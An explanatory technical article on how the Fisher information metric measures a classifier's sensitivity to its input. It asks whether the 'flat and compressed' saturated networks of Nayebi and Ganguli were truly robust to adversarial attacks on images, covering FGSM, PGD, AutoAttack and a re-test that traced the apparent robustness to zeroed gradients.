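# Flat and compressed representations in deep networks: what information geometry measures and whether it explains adversarial robustness

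## What do flat, compressed and robust mean for a neural network?

Adversarial robustness is a neural network's ability to keep classifying an input correctly after someone slightly alters it to cause a mistake. Ordinarily trained networks have almost none. In *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, Nayebi and Ganguli (2017) proposed a geometric explanation for why some networks that recognise handwritten digits are exceptions. Such a network might resist these alterations because its output is flat around each input, meaning that small changes barely move it, and because it responds to changes in only a few directions.

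They described these networks' internal representations as "flat and compressed". Both words have several meanings in research on neural networks, and it is easy to mistake evidence for one meaning as evidence for another. Separating these meanings requires a few definitions.

### From pixels to probabilities

A classifier takes a list of numbers and returns a class. For a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels the list has 784 entries, and the set of all such lists is the input space. The network processes the list in layers. Layer l multiplies the vector that it receives by a matrix of weights W, adds a vector of constants b, and passes each entry through a fixed nonlinear function φ, the activation function:

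xₗ = φ(Wₗ xₗ₋₁ + bₗ)

The vector xₗ is the layer's representation of the input. A common choice of φ is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. An older choice is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that levels off near 0 and 1.

The last layer produces one score per class, the logits z, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network predicts the class with the largest probability, and the decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the top two classes tie. Adding the same number to every logit does not change the probabilities. Multiplying every logit by 10 does not change the prediction, but it raises the first probability from 0.67 to above 0.9999.

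During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to lower a loss. The usual loss is the cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct class.

### The Jacobian and its singular values

The Jacobian J is the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the input, with one row per logit and one column per input entry. A small input change Δx changes the logits by approximately J Δx.

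A toy network with two pixels and two logits might have a Jacobian J with rows (1.05, −0.95) and (−0.95, 1.05) at some input. Brightening the first pixel by 0.1 and darkening the second by 0.1 changes the logits by 0.2 and −0.2, which is twice the length of the input change. Brightening both pixels by 0.1 changes each logit by only 0.01, a tenth of the length of the input change. These factors, 2 and 0.1, are the largest and smallest for any direction, and they are the singular values of J. J maps a small circle of input changes to an ellipse whose semi-axes are 2 and 0.1 times the circle's radius.

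Brightening both pixels does not change the probabilities, because it raises both logits equally and the softmax cancels the shift. The Fisher metric measures distance between probability distributions, so it gives this change zero length. The singular values of J alone do not account for the cancellation.

Nayebi and Ganguli count the input directions to which a network is sensitive by the number of large singular values. With 784 inputs and ten classes, J has ten rows and therefore at most ten non-zero singular values, regardless of training. At least 774 independent input directions therefore leave the logits unchanged to first order, so describing a network as sensitive to few directions is informative only in comparison with other networks. The Jacobian is also specific to a single input, and any step that isn't tiny can change it substantially.

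### Adversarial examples and robust accuracy

The term "adversarial example" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), in which Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues changed a network's predictions by altering test images too slightly for a person to see. The altered images also tended to fool other networks, including some trained on different images.

To measure robustness, researchers first fix how large a perturbation may be. The l∞ (l-infinity) norm of a perturbation is the largest change to any single entry, and the l2 norm is its Euclidean length. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers with limits that are now standard. The limits for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, are 8/255 in l∞ and 0.5 in l2. The limit for the larger photographs of ImageNet is 4/255 in l∞. A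 limit of 8/255 lets every colour value change by up to eight levels on a scale of 256 brightness levels.

The two CIFAR-10 limits allow different perturbations. An image has 3,072 colour values, and changing all of them by the l∞ limit of 8/255 gives a perturbation of l2 length 1.74, well over the l2 limit of 0.5. Changing a single value by 0.5 stays within the l2 limit but is about sixteen times the l∞ limit.

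Suppose that J is the same everywhere in the toy network and that the first logit leads the second by 1. The lead falls by 2 for each unit the first pixel darkens, and by another 2 for each unit the second brightens, so changing each pixel by 0.25 reduces it to zero. An adversarial example therefore exists at this input for any l∞ limit above 0.25, and none exists for limits below 0.25. Robustness at an input depends on the size of the lead relative to the slope, not on the slope alone.

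Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly under every permitted perturbation. Computing it exactly is intractable in general (NP-hard even for single-layer networks, as Croce and colleagues note), so researchers run attacks and count the inputs that are still classified correctly. The result depends on the attack and on the limit on perturbation size, and it is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, since a better attack can only lower it. The review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) also describes a second measure, the average distance from an input to the decision boundary, which needs no such limit.

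### Attacks and adversarial training

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed adversarial vulnerability largely to the way small changes to many inputs add up. If a unit sums n inputs with weights of average size m, moving every input by ε in the direction that raises the sum increases it by ε × m × n. With 3,072 inputs, weights of size 0.1 and ε = 8/255, the increase is 9.6. Random noise of the same size per input mostly cancels out and typically moves the sum by about 0.2.

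The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is an attack that applies this reasoning to a whole network. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and moves every input entry by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign. One step is enough if the network is close to linear for changes of up to ε per entry.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. If a step leaves the permitted region, PGD moves back to the nearest permitted point. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started PGD from many random points around the same image and found that the final losses were similar. They conjectured that no other attack that uses only gradients would do much better.

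PGD can still fail if the step size or loss is poorly chosen. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) therefore introduced AutoAttack, which needs no tuning. It runs four attacks in turn, each on the inputs for which the earlier ones failed: two versions of PGD with automatic step sizes, a search for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction, and a search that uses the network's outputs but no gradients. Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 published models and found almost all of them less robust than the original papers had reported.

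Adversarial training puts an attack inside the training loop. At each step the algorithm attacks the current network and then adjusts the weights θ to lower the loss L on the resulting examples, which amounts to solving

min over θ of the average of [ max over permitted δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where x is an input, y its correct class and δ the perturbation. The choice of inner attack matters a good deal. At large limits, Mądry and colleagues found, networks trained on FGSM examples had no resistance to PGD.

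Their PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, 56.1% under FGSM and 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD. RobustBench lists their method at 44.04% under AutoAttack. An ordinary network on the same leaderboard scores 94.78% on unaltered images and 0.0% under attack, while the top entry as of April 2026 scored 93.68% and 73.71%. Gaining robustness usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 96 robust CIFAR-10 networks with ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture, and the robust ones were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on these images.

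### Three things that "flat" can describe

In the 2017 claim, "flat" describes a network's map from inputs to outputs, and means that the output hardly changes across a region of input space. Goodfellow and colleagues had already pointed out that a deep network can at least represent a function that is constant near its training points and still gives different points different outputs, which a shallow linear model cannot do.

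If the output is constant over the whole permitted region around a correctly classified input, that region contains no adversarial example. Flatness at the input alone guarantees much less. For example, a classifier with two classes and a single input number x could give the first class probability sigmoid(1000x). At x = 0.1 this probability equals 1 to more than 40 decimal places and its slope is almost zero, but the decision boundary is only 0.1 away, at x = 0. If the probability were sigmoid(x) instead, the slope at 0.1 would be about a quarter, and the boundary would still be at x = 0.

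Croce and Hein demonstrated the same problem on a real CIFAR-10 network. When a network is almost certain of the correct class, the gradient of the cross-entropy becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, which gives PGD no direction in which to change the input. Dividing all the logits by a constant doesn't change the network's predictions, but it restored the gradients and made the attack far more effective. Gradient masking is apparent robustness that arises because an attack receives useless gradients.

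A flat minimum is a setting of the weights around which the training loss changes slowly while the data stay fixed. With a single weight w, the minimum at zero is flat for a loss of 0.01w² and sharp for a loss of 100w².

"Flat" can also mean unbent. As an input moves along a straight line, a layer's activations trace a curve, and over a sheet of inputs they trace a surface. A linear layer that multiplies its input by 1,000 maps a straight line to another straight line, so it is flat in this sense even though it is very steep. Two ReLU units with activations max(0, x) and max(0, −x) fold the line into a right angle at x = 0 without stretching it anywhere. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues similarly call a decision boundary, or the loss as a function of the input, flat when it has low curvature. They caution that, for classifiers in general, how easily a change to an input can fool the classifier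 depends on the input's distance to the boundary, not on the boundary's shape.

### Four things that "compressed" can describe

- Small input changes shrink in most or all directions, which is local compression. A layer that multiplies every input by 0.1 does this, and all its singular values are 0.1.
- The representations of a whole dataset occupy few dimensions. If the activations of a 100-unit layer lie in a single plane for all of 10,000 images, its representation dimension is 2.
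- The weight matrix has low rank, or most of its entries are zero (it is sparse). A 100-by-100 matrix of rank one is the product of a column and a row, so 200 numbers specify all 10,000 entries.
- The representation has little mutual information with the input, meaning that knowledge of the representation narrows down the input only slightly. A unit that equals 1 for odd digits and 0 for even ones carries at most one bit about the image.

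A two-by-two example shows that these properties are distinct. Suppose a weight matrix has rows (50, −50) and (−50, 50), and its outputs are logits. The matrix has rank one, so its outputs lie on a single line for any dataset. Its singular values are 100 and 0, so it responds to only one input direction. But if the first logit leads by 1, changing each pixel by 0.005 can close the gap, whereas the toy network above requires a change of 0.25 per pixel.

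The matrix with 0.1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere behaves in the opposite way. It has full rank, so its outputs can fill the plane, but no l∞ change smaller than 5 can reverse a lead of 1. It also loses no information, since multiplying the output by ten recovers the input. The comparison requires equal leads, because multiplying all of a network's logits by 50 makes both the singular values and the lead 50 times larger without moving the decision boundary.

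Nayebi and Ganguli use two of these senses. In their abstract they describe representations "sensitive to very few input dimensions", and in their discussion they call the representations "low dimensional". The first phrase fits what they measured, which was the singular values of the Jacobian along straight paths between pairs of images. The second would require counting the dimensions that the activations occupy over many images, which they did not do. The two measures can differ widely. A network that sorts images into ten well-separated clusters can respond to a single direction at each input while its activations spread over nine dimensions, because that direction can change from one input to the next.

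## How does the Fisher metric measure a network's sensitivity to its input?

Nayebi and Ganguli used the Fisher metric to measure how far a network's output probabilities move when its input changes, so they could check whether the network's map is flat. The metric comes from information geometry, the branch of mathematics that treats families of distributions as curved spaces.

If the class probabilities pᵢ change by small amounts dpᵢ, the squared Fisher length of the change is

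ds² = Σᵢ dpᵢ² / pᵢ

The metric divides by pᵢ, so the same change in probability has a greater length when the class is improbable. With two classes, the squared length is dp² / (p(1 − p)), so an increase of 0.001 in p has a length of 0.002 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99.

### The link to KL divergence

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a standard measure of how far a distribution q departs from a distribution p:

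KL(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

It is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise. For nearby distributions it reduces to the Fisher length. Write qᵢ = pᵢ + dpᵢ, and use the approximation log(1 + u) ≈ u − u²/2 for small u:

KL(p‖q) = −Σᵢ pᵢ log(1 + dpᵢ/pᵢ) ≈ −Σᵢ dpᵢ + ½ Σᵢ dpᵢ²/pᵢ

Both sets of probabilities sum to 1, so the changes dpᵢ sum to zero and the first term vanishes. The remaining term is ½ ds², half the squared Fisher length.

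In a classifier the probabilities depend on the input x. If gᵢ is the gradient of log pᵢ with respect to x, a small input change d alters pᵢ by about pᵢ(gᵢ·d). Substituting this gives

KL(p(x)‖p(x + d)) ≈ ½ dᵀ G d, where G = Σᵢ pᵢ gᵢ gᵢᵀ

The input metric G is a matrix with one row and one column per pixel. For a small change d to the input, dᵀGd is the squared Fisher length of the resulting change in the output.

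*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) tested the formula on language models by changing internal activations instead of pixels. In 99 measurements on 11 models, the actual divergence was 0.948 to 1.224 times the predicted divergence, with a median ratio of 1.000. The changes were deliberately small, so the test does not show how large a change the formula holds for.

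### What Chentsov's theorem settles

Other formulas could assign lengths to changes in probability, such as the Euclidean Σ dpᵢ². Chentsov's theorem singles out the Fisher metric by requiring that lengths stay the same when an outcome is split at random. Suppose a classifier gives "dog" the probability p, and a fair coin toss splits this outcome into "dog, heads" and "dog, tails", each with probability p/2. The coin carries no information about the image, so the split should not affect the length of any change in the output. The Fisher contribution of the two new outcomes is 2 × (dp/2)² / (p/2) = dp²/p, the same as before, whereas the Euclidean contribution drops from dp² to dp²/2.

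Chentsov's theorem, in the version that *The Fisher metric as a metric on the cotangent bundle* (2023) reviews, covers distributions over any finite number of outcomes. Up to a constant factor, the Fisher metric is the only metric that never changes when outcomes are split into finer ones in fixed proportions. *The uniqueness of the Fisher metric as information metric* (2013) points out that Chentsov defined the metric only where all probabilities are positive, which is always true of softmax probabilities. The uniqueness also depends on applying the requirement to all finite models at once. *Chentsov's theorem for exponential families* (2017) notes that results of this kind leave open whether a single model might have another natural metric.

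To say that one change to an image is worse than another of the same size, a researcher also has to choose how to measure the size of a change, because the output probabilities do not determine this.

### From logits to pixels

For a softmax output the metric has a simple form in terms of the logits z. Since log pₖ = zₖ − log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), the derivative of log pₖ with respect to zᵢ is 1 − pᵢ if i = k and −pᵢ otherwise. Averaging the products of these derivatives over the classes, with weights pₖ, gives

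G_F = diag(p) − p pᵀ

where diag(p) is the matrix with the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If the logits change by a vector u, then uᵀG_F u = Σ pᵢuᵢ² − (Σ pᵢuᵢ)². This is the variance of the logit changes when each class has weight pᵢ. For logits of 2, 1 and 0, raising the first by 0.1 gives a variance of 0.0022. Half of that is 0.00111, and the exact KL divergence is 0.00110.

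An input change d alters the logits by J d, where J is the Jacobian, so the squared length of the output change is (J d)ᵀG_F(J d). The input metric is therefore

G = Jᵀ G_F J

The length element, dl = √(dᵀGd), is the Fisher length of the output change caused by a small input step d. Nayebi and Ganguli plotted it at each point along straight lines between images. Adding it up along a line gives the line's total Fisher length.

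These path lengths have a lower limit. Substituting rᵢ = √pᵢ turns ds² into 4 Σ drᵢ², and the rᵢ² sum to 1, so the distributions form part of a sphere of radius 2. On this sphere, certainty of one class is a quarter of a great circle from certainty of another, a distance of π. In any network, a path from a confidently classified 1 to a confidently classified 7 therefore has a length of at least about π, so a network that is flat along most of the path must be steep somewhere on the rest.

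G is symmetric, so its eigenvectors form a set of perpendicular input directions. Each direction's eigenvalue λ is the squared Fisher length of a step of l2 length 1 in that direction. A step d of l2 length ε splits into components along the eigenvectors, and its squared Fisher length dᵀGd is ε² times a weighted average of the eigenvalues. That average is largest when the whole step lies along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, λ_max. *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the largest KL divergence that a small step of length ε can cause as ε²λ_max/2.

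### At most C − 1 sensitive directions

If every logit changes by the same amount, the variance of the changes is zero. Equivalently, multiplying G_F by a vector of ones gives p − p(Σpᵢ) = 0. With C classes, G_F therefore has rank at most C − 1, and so does G = JᵀG_F J, because multiplying by J cannot raise the rank. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't affect the output probabilities, but Nayebi and Ganguli mistakenly describe this change as a rescaling of the logits.

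For a ten-class classifier of 784-pixel images, the Fisher metric has at most nine independent locally sensitive directions, compared with ten for the Jacobian, whether or not the network is robust. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the Fisher metric's limit is 999.

The rank is hard to measure because rounding errors can turn a zero eigenvalue into a tiny non-zero one. Grementieri and Fioresi (2021), in *Model-centric Data Manifold*, therefore looked at the sum of the eigenvalues. They expected the eigenvalues to be nearly zero in a fully trained network, so they used a partly trained classifier for MNIST, the standard set of 28-by-28 images of handwritten digits. The sum was close to its value at the start of training, so they inferred that the rank should be C − 1 almost everywhere. That inference is loose, because one large eigenvalue can give the same sum as nine moderate ones.

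The sizes of the eigenvalues do vary between networks, and they depend on both the Jacobian and the probabilities. The absolute values in row i of G_F add up to 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which leads to

λ_max(G) ≤ 2 max pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) × (largest singular value of J)²

*Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives this bound without the factor of 2. That version fails for two equally likely classes whose logits equal the two inputs, because the top eigenvalue is ½ and the paper's formula gives an upper bound of ¼. In either version, the metric can be small because the logits change slowly or because the network is confident.

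### A two-class example

Suppose that an input has two entries and that the first class's logit exceeds the second's by w·x, with w = (3, 4). The probability of the first class is p = sigmoid(w·x), and the input metric is

G = p(1 − p) w wᵀ

The metric has rank one, as the bound requires. Its top eigenvector is w/5 = (0.6, 0.8), with eigenvalue 25p(1 − p). Moving the input in the perpendicular direction, (0.8, −0.6), does not change the output probabilities.

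At x = (0.6, 0.8), the logit difference is 5, so p = 0.993 and the top eigenvalue is 0.166. At the decision boundary, p = 0.5 and the eigenvalue is 6.25, about 38 times as large. The boundary is at an l2 distance of 1 from x, since moving one unit along −w/5 lowers the logit difference from 5 to 0.

The local formula is inaccurate over that distance. For a step of length 1 along the top eigenvector, it predicts a KL divergence of 0.083 in either direction, but the actual divergence is 0.65 for the step to the boundary and 0.027 for the step away from it. The metric at x therefore does not measure how quickly the output changes closer to the boundary. Multiplying w by a constant would also change the metric without moving the boundary.

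In this example, the best attack depends on the input norm. Under an l2 limit, it moves along (−0.6, −0.8) and reaches the boundary at a length of 1. Under an l∞ limit, it lowers both entries equally, which reduces the logit difference by 7 per unit, and reaches the boundary at about 0.71. The top eigenvector also depends on the input's units, even though changing them leaves the classifier and its probabilities the same. If we record the second entry in units half as large, the weights become (3, 2), and the top eigenvector corresponds to a change proportional to (3, 1) on the original scale instead of (3, 4).

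### The top eigenvector as an attack

Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues (2018), in *The Adversarial Attack and Detection under the Fisher Information Metric*, used the top eigenvector as the direction of a one-step attack. An eigenvector's sign is arbitrary, so they chose the sign that raises the loss. They compared this attack with a single step along the gradient of the loss on three datasets, using a different network for each, and searched for the smallest l2 perturbation that fooled the network. The average size of that perturbation was 1.80 for the eigenvector and 2.11 for the gradient on MNIST, 1.06 and 1.11 on CIFAR-10, and 0.47 and 0.48 on ImageNet.

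The gains on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are small. With two classes, every gradient of a log-probability lies along w, so the two attacks take the same step. In a classifier with more classes, they take nearly the same step when one wrong class has almost all of the probability not assigned to the correct class. This may partly explain why the gains are small.

For CIFAR-10, G has 3,072 rows and columns, but Wei and colleagues avoid computing it in full by obtaining its top eigenvector from a 10-by-10 matrix with the same non-zero eigenvalues. Their theory assumes an l2 limit on the perturbation, but their training algorithm keeps only the sign of each entry of the eigenvector and moves every colour value by the same amount, which is an l∞ step. With two classes, this step is still the best one under an l∞ limit, but with more classes it may not be.

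A large KL divergence also doesn't guarantee a changed prediction, because probability can move between two wrong classes while the correct one remains the most probable. Wei and colleagues criticise attacks on the loss because the loss can rise while the predicted class stays the same. Maximising KL divergence has a similar problem.

### Size, volume and curvature

Papers on this subject use "flat" and "curvature" for several properties of the metric, and a network can have one without another.

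The size of the Fisher metric G is how large its eigenvalues are. One measure of size is the volume element, the square root of the determinant of G, which is the factor by which the metric scales the volume of a small patch of input space. Eigenvalues of 100 and 0.0001 give a volume element of 0.1, as do two eigenvalues of 0.1, but the most sensitive direction is a thousand times as sensitive in the first case, measured by squared length. For a whole image, the determinant is zero because G has rank at most C − 1, so the volume element is useful only on low-dimensional sets of inputs or after leaving out the insensitive directions.

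Intrinsic curvature is determined by distances within a space. On a sphere, for example, it makes the angles of a triangle add up to more than 180 degrees. A metric that is the same at every point has no intrinsic curvature, however large its eigenvalues. With two input entries and three classes, any region where G has full rank has the same geometry as part of a sphere of radius 2 when distances are measured with G. Its intrinsic curvature is therefore ¼ for every choice of weights, so this curvature cannot distinguish robust networks from fragile ones.

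Extrinsic curvature is the bending of a curve or surface inside a larger space. For example, two ReLU units can fold a straight line of inputs.

Nayebi and Ganguli use "flat" to describe size, meaning that the length element is close to zero. When Zhao and colleagues write that earlier attacks presume a flat input space, they mean one with ordinary Euclidean distances, which has no intrinsic curvature. They also mention that exponential families, which include softmax distributions, are flat "under the e-connection". A connection is a rule for comparing directions at different points, and softmax distributions count as flat under this one even though they form part of a sphere. "Curvature" also has more than one meaning. Zhao and colleagues use it for the eigenvalues of G, because these are the second derivatives of the KL divergence, and Zhang and colleagues use it for G itself, so both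 use it to describe size.

### The directions in which the metric vanishes

At each input, the directions d with dᵀGd = 0 form the kernel of G. A path that follows these directions at every point never changes the output. In *Canonical foliations of neural networks* (2022), Tron, Couellan and Puechmorel studied the surfaces these paths trace out. They call each surface a leaf and the family of leaves, which fills the input space, a foliation. For the two-class network above, the leaves are the parallel lines on which 3x₁ + 4x₂ is constant. In a digit classifier whose metric has rank nine, an image can move any distance along its 775-dimensional leaf without changing the probabilities.

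It's less clear how the leaves relate to the data. Tron and colleagues credit Grementieri and Fioresi with showing that training images lie along leaves of a foliation. However, *Geometry of Singular Foliations and Learning Manifolds in ReLU Networks* (2024) describes an earlier study of this kind, based on the metric's low rank, as unable to link the foliation to the manifold hypothesis, which holds that natural data lie near a low-dimensional surface.

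An attacker has to move across the leaves. At any input the top eigenvector points across them at a right angle, but if the leaves bend, the best direction changes during the step. The ideal attack in Tron and colleagues' formulation follows a geodesic, the equivalent of a straight line under the Fisher metric, and goes as far as possible in Fisher distance within a Euclidean limit. Finding it would mean solving a differential equation for every candidate. They approximate it with two straight steps:

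1. Move along the top eigenvector of G at the original input, using part of the permitted distance.
2. Recompute G at the new point and use the rest of the distance along the top eigenvector there.

If the leaves are parallel lines, both steps have the same direction, and the result is the same as the one-step attack of Zhao and colleagues.

The first test of the two-step attack used the XOR function, which equals 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. The network had eight hidden units, and the attacks started from 5,000 random points. The first step used 60% of the permitted distance. Over the whole input square, the two-step attack raised the share of attacks that fooled the network by about half a percentage point. Near the centre of the square, where the leaves bend most, the gain peaked at almost one percentage point.

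On MNIST, they attacked a network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers, at l2 limits from 0 to 10. They plot the results but don't give the gains as numbers. The two attacks performed about equally at small limits, and the two-step attack did much better at intermediate ones. They say the approximations behind the attack no longer make sense at the largest limits. A limit of 10 is very large for these images, since it allows every pixel to change by 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1.

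Tron and colleagues conclude that curvature plays an important role in robustness. Their derivation expresses the change in G between the two steps through the Riemann tensor, which describes intrinsic curvature. But in the XOR network, the curves that cross the leaves have no intrinsic curvature because they are one-dimensional. There, they measure extrinsic curvature, which is the rate at which the direction across the leaves rotates in ordinary input space.

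The eigenvector attack in this comparison also evaluates the network's derivatives twice, while the gradient attack evaluates them only once. Gradient attacks also tend to improve when they can recompute the gradient halfway, so a fairer test of the geometric explanation would give both attacks two steps. The journal version, *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks Through Canonical Riemannian Foliations* (Tron et al., 2024), adds AutoAttack to the comparison and claims an advantage at every limit. That is a strong claim for a two-step method, since most of AutoAttack's attacks take many steps.

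## What did the saturated-network experiment find, and did it survive re-testing?

Nayebi and Ganguli developed the networks they called flat and compressed by trying to copy a property of biological neurons. Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed adversarial vulnerability on units that add up many small input changes, which real neurons do little of. A neuron receives signals along branching fibres called dendrites, where ion channels limit linear summation to about 10 to 100 inputs. The channels also behave like switches with a high threshold, so many parts of a dendrite are either far below or far above it, where a small change in the input has almost no effect.

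Nayebi and Ganguli used standard kinds of network rather than models of dendrites. They trained each network to be saturated, meaning that most of its units sat where their activation function has nearly zero slope, and then checked whether small perturbations could still pass through the network.

### The saturation penalty

The direct way to make a network insensitive is to penalise the entries of its Jacobian during training. Nayebi and Ganguli considered this too expensive for large networks. Penalising the Jacobian of each layer separately is cheaper, but it can still be slow for wide layers and tends to lower accuracy. They instead adapted a penalty that Goroshin and LeCun had designed in 2013 for autoencoders, which are networks that learn to reconstruct their input. It adds to the training loss the term

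λ Σ φ_c(h)

where the sum runs over all units in all layers, h is the summed input to a unit before the activation function, and φ_c(h) measures how far h is from the nearest region of zero slope. A ReLU has zero slope for negative inputs, so its penalty is max(0, h): an input of 3 costs 3, and an input of −2 costs nothing. The slope of a sigmoid σ never quite reaches zero, so for sigmoids they penalised the slope itself, σ(h)(1 − σ(h)). This is 0.25 at h = 0 and 0.007 at h = 5.

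The researchers found it essential to anneal the weight λ, starting it at zero and increasing it during training. For the sigmoid network, λ rose to 1.74 in steps of 0.001, and for the ReLU network, to about 4 × 10⁻⁸ in steps of 10⁻¹⁰. The convolutional network was easier to train, and its λ went to 10⁻⁵ in a single step.

### Accuracy against a one-step attack

Nayebi and Ganguli compared ordinary training, adversarial training on FGSM examples and saturation on MNIST, using two three-layer fully connected networks and one convolutional network. The attack was FGSM with an l∞ limit of 0.25, which lets every pixel change by up to a quarter of the full brightness range. Each cell below gives the accuracy on unaltered test images and then the accuracy under attack.

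| Network | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Saturation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 97.6%, 0% | 92.27%, 81.71% | 97.01%, 94.43% |
| ReLU | 98.1%, 0.41% | 92.29%, 91.04% | 95.24%, 94.59% |
| Convolutional | 99.35%, 5.62% | 99.32%, 83.83% | 99.33%, 98.45% |

The saturated networks performed best under attack in every architecture, without any training on adversarial examples. Saturation lowered the convolutional network's accuracy on unaltered images by only 0.02 percentage points. These results would be remarkable if they measured robustness, because adversarial training usually reduces accuracy on such images and takes more computing time.

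However, the comparison has a weak baseline. In Mądry and colleagues' tests, training on FGSM examples with large perturbation limits gave no resistance to PGD, so a high score against FGSM is poor evidence of robustness for the adversarially trained networks too.

### Attacks that take many steps

Nayebi and Ganguli also tried stronger attacks. They picked a source image and a wrong target class, then changed the image step by step to lower the cross-entropy for that class. With Adam, a version of gradient descent that adapts its step size, they fooled the ordinary network within about ten steps. In several cases they could not fool the saturated network, including an attempt to turn a 3 into a 7 that they ran for as many as 30 million steps.

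They then used L-BFGS, which also estimates second derivatives. With 1,000 steps, they failed to fool the saturated sigmoid network in most cases, even when they started from the image it classified least confidently. When they started from the images it classified most confidently, they succeeded in only five cases. They usually fooled the ordinary network in one or two steps.

These failures are evidence that the search did not work, whatever the true distance to the boundary. The attack had no limit on how far the image could move, so it could have replaced the 3 with a picture of a 7. Such a solution certainly existed, because one of the straight lines that Nayebi and Ganguli examined in their geometric analysis runs from a 3 to a 7, and it ends at an image that the saturated network confidently classifies as a 7. Adam had still not found a solution after 30 million steps.

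L-BFGS has the same difficulty. It uses second derivatives, but it estimates them from differences between successive gradients, which provide no useful information when the gradients are zero or consist of rounding errors.

### Heavy-tailed weights in linear classifiers

Saturation also gave the weights a heavy-tailed (high-kurtosis) distribution, in which most stayed close to zero and a few became extreme. Connection strengths in the brain have a similar distribution. Nayebi and Ganguli argued that heavy tails could protect even a linear classifier, without any saturation.

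Take two classes with perpendicular weight vectors w₁ and w₂, and assign an input x to class 2 if (w₂ − w₁)·x is positive. Let the input be w₁ itself, the ideal member of class 1. The best l∞ attack moves each entry by ε in the direction of the sign of w₂ − w₁, and it succeeds once ε exceeds

ε_min = ‖w₁‖₂² / ‖w₂ − w₁‖₁

The numerator is the squared Euclidean length of w₁, and the denominator is the sum of the absolute entries of w₂ − w₁. Suppose both vectors have 10,000 entries and length 1. If every entry is 0.01 or −0.01, the denominator is 100 and ε_min is 0.01. If each vector has a single non-zero entry, the denominator is 2 and ε_min is 0.5.

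To test less extreme cases, they drew random vectors with 20,000 entries from distributions with increasingly heavy tails and divided ε_min by the average absolute entry of w₁. This ratio rose to almost 40% above its value for normally distributed weights. With weights drawn from a layer of the saturated network, it was as much as 300% higher than with weights from the same layer of the ordinary network.

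Part of that gain comes from dividing by the average entry, which is smaller in a heavy-tailed vector of the same Euclidean length, so the ratio rises even if ε_min does not. For the heaviest tails in their family of distributions, a direct calculation for vectors with very many entries gives an ε_min only about 8% above its value for normal weights.

The protection also depends on the norm. Under an l2 limit, the distance from w₁ to the boundary is 1/√2 for any two perpendicular unit vectors, heavy-tailed or not. And the argument assumes that the input has the same heavy-tailed entries as the weights, which an image of a digit may not have. Heavy tails may therefore help against l∞ attacks in some linear problems, but this doesn't establish that they protected the saturated networks.

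### Long flat stretches and sharp peaks

To gather geometric evidence, Nayebi and Ganguli took the image that a network classified most confidently in each of two classes and moved along the straight line between the two images. At each point they computed the length element, the class probabilities and the singular values of the Jacobian.

In the ordinary sigmoid network, the length element varied smoothly along the line. In the saturated network, it was flat over long stretches and peaked sharply where the predicted class changed. At a class change, several singular values rose in the ordinary network, but only one rose in the saturated network.

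Their plots, all from the sigmoid networks, cover four lines between images: from a 1 to a 7, a 3 to a 7, a 6 to a 9 and a 0 to a 6. They mention a similar trend for the ReLU network without showing the data, and they report no geometry for the convolutional network, which had the highest accuracy under attack. A line between two confidently classified images also doesn't show where the nearest boundary is, because an attacker can move away from the source image in any other direction.

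They thought both features probably made the networks robust, because a gradient-based attack would have difficulty moving through a flat region and an attacker would have fewer sensitive directions to exploit. The flatness argument is about how hard it is for a gradient-based attack to find an adversarial example, which can be hard even if the decision boundary is close to the input.

A second line of evidence came from the layers' activations on 100 test images per class. Both networks gathered each class into a tight cluster, but the clusters were further apart in the saturated network. The researchers inferred that an attacker would need a larger input perturbation to cross between clusters. This follows only if the layers do not also amplify input changes more near the boundary, and the sharp peaks suggest that they do.

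### Brendel and Bethge's re-test

In *Comment on Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, Brendel and Bethge (2017) offered a simpler explanation for the results within weeks. They trained three-layer sigmoid and ReLU networks with the saturation penalty and reproduced the apparent robustness. The saturated sigmoid network had 97.2% accuracy on unaltered images and 96.6% under FGSM, where an ordinary network had 2.5%. The saturated network's weights and activations were also distributed similarly to those in the original experiment.

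They then found that more than 98% of the gradient entries in the saturated sigmoid network were exactly zero, and the rest were sixteen orders of magnitude smaller than in the ordinary network. For 97.9% of the images, every entry was zero. FGSM changes each pixel according to the sign of its gradient entry, so it returned these images unchanged. The attack succeeded on 62% of the images with at least one non-zero entry.

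The zeros come from rounding in computer arithmetic. To find the gradient, the computer multiplies the slopes of the units from input to output. The slope of a sigmoid is σ(h)(1 − σ(h)). In standard 32-bit arithmetic, σ(h) rounds to exactly 1 once h exceeds about 17, so the computed slope is exactly zero even though the true slope is not.

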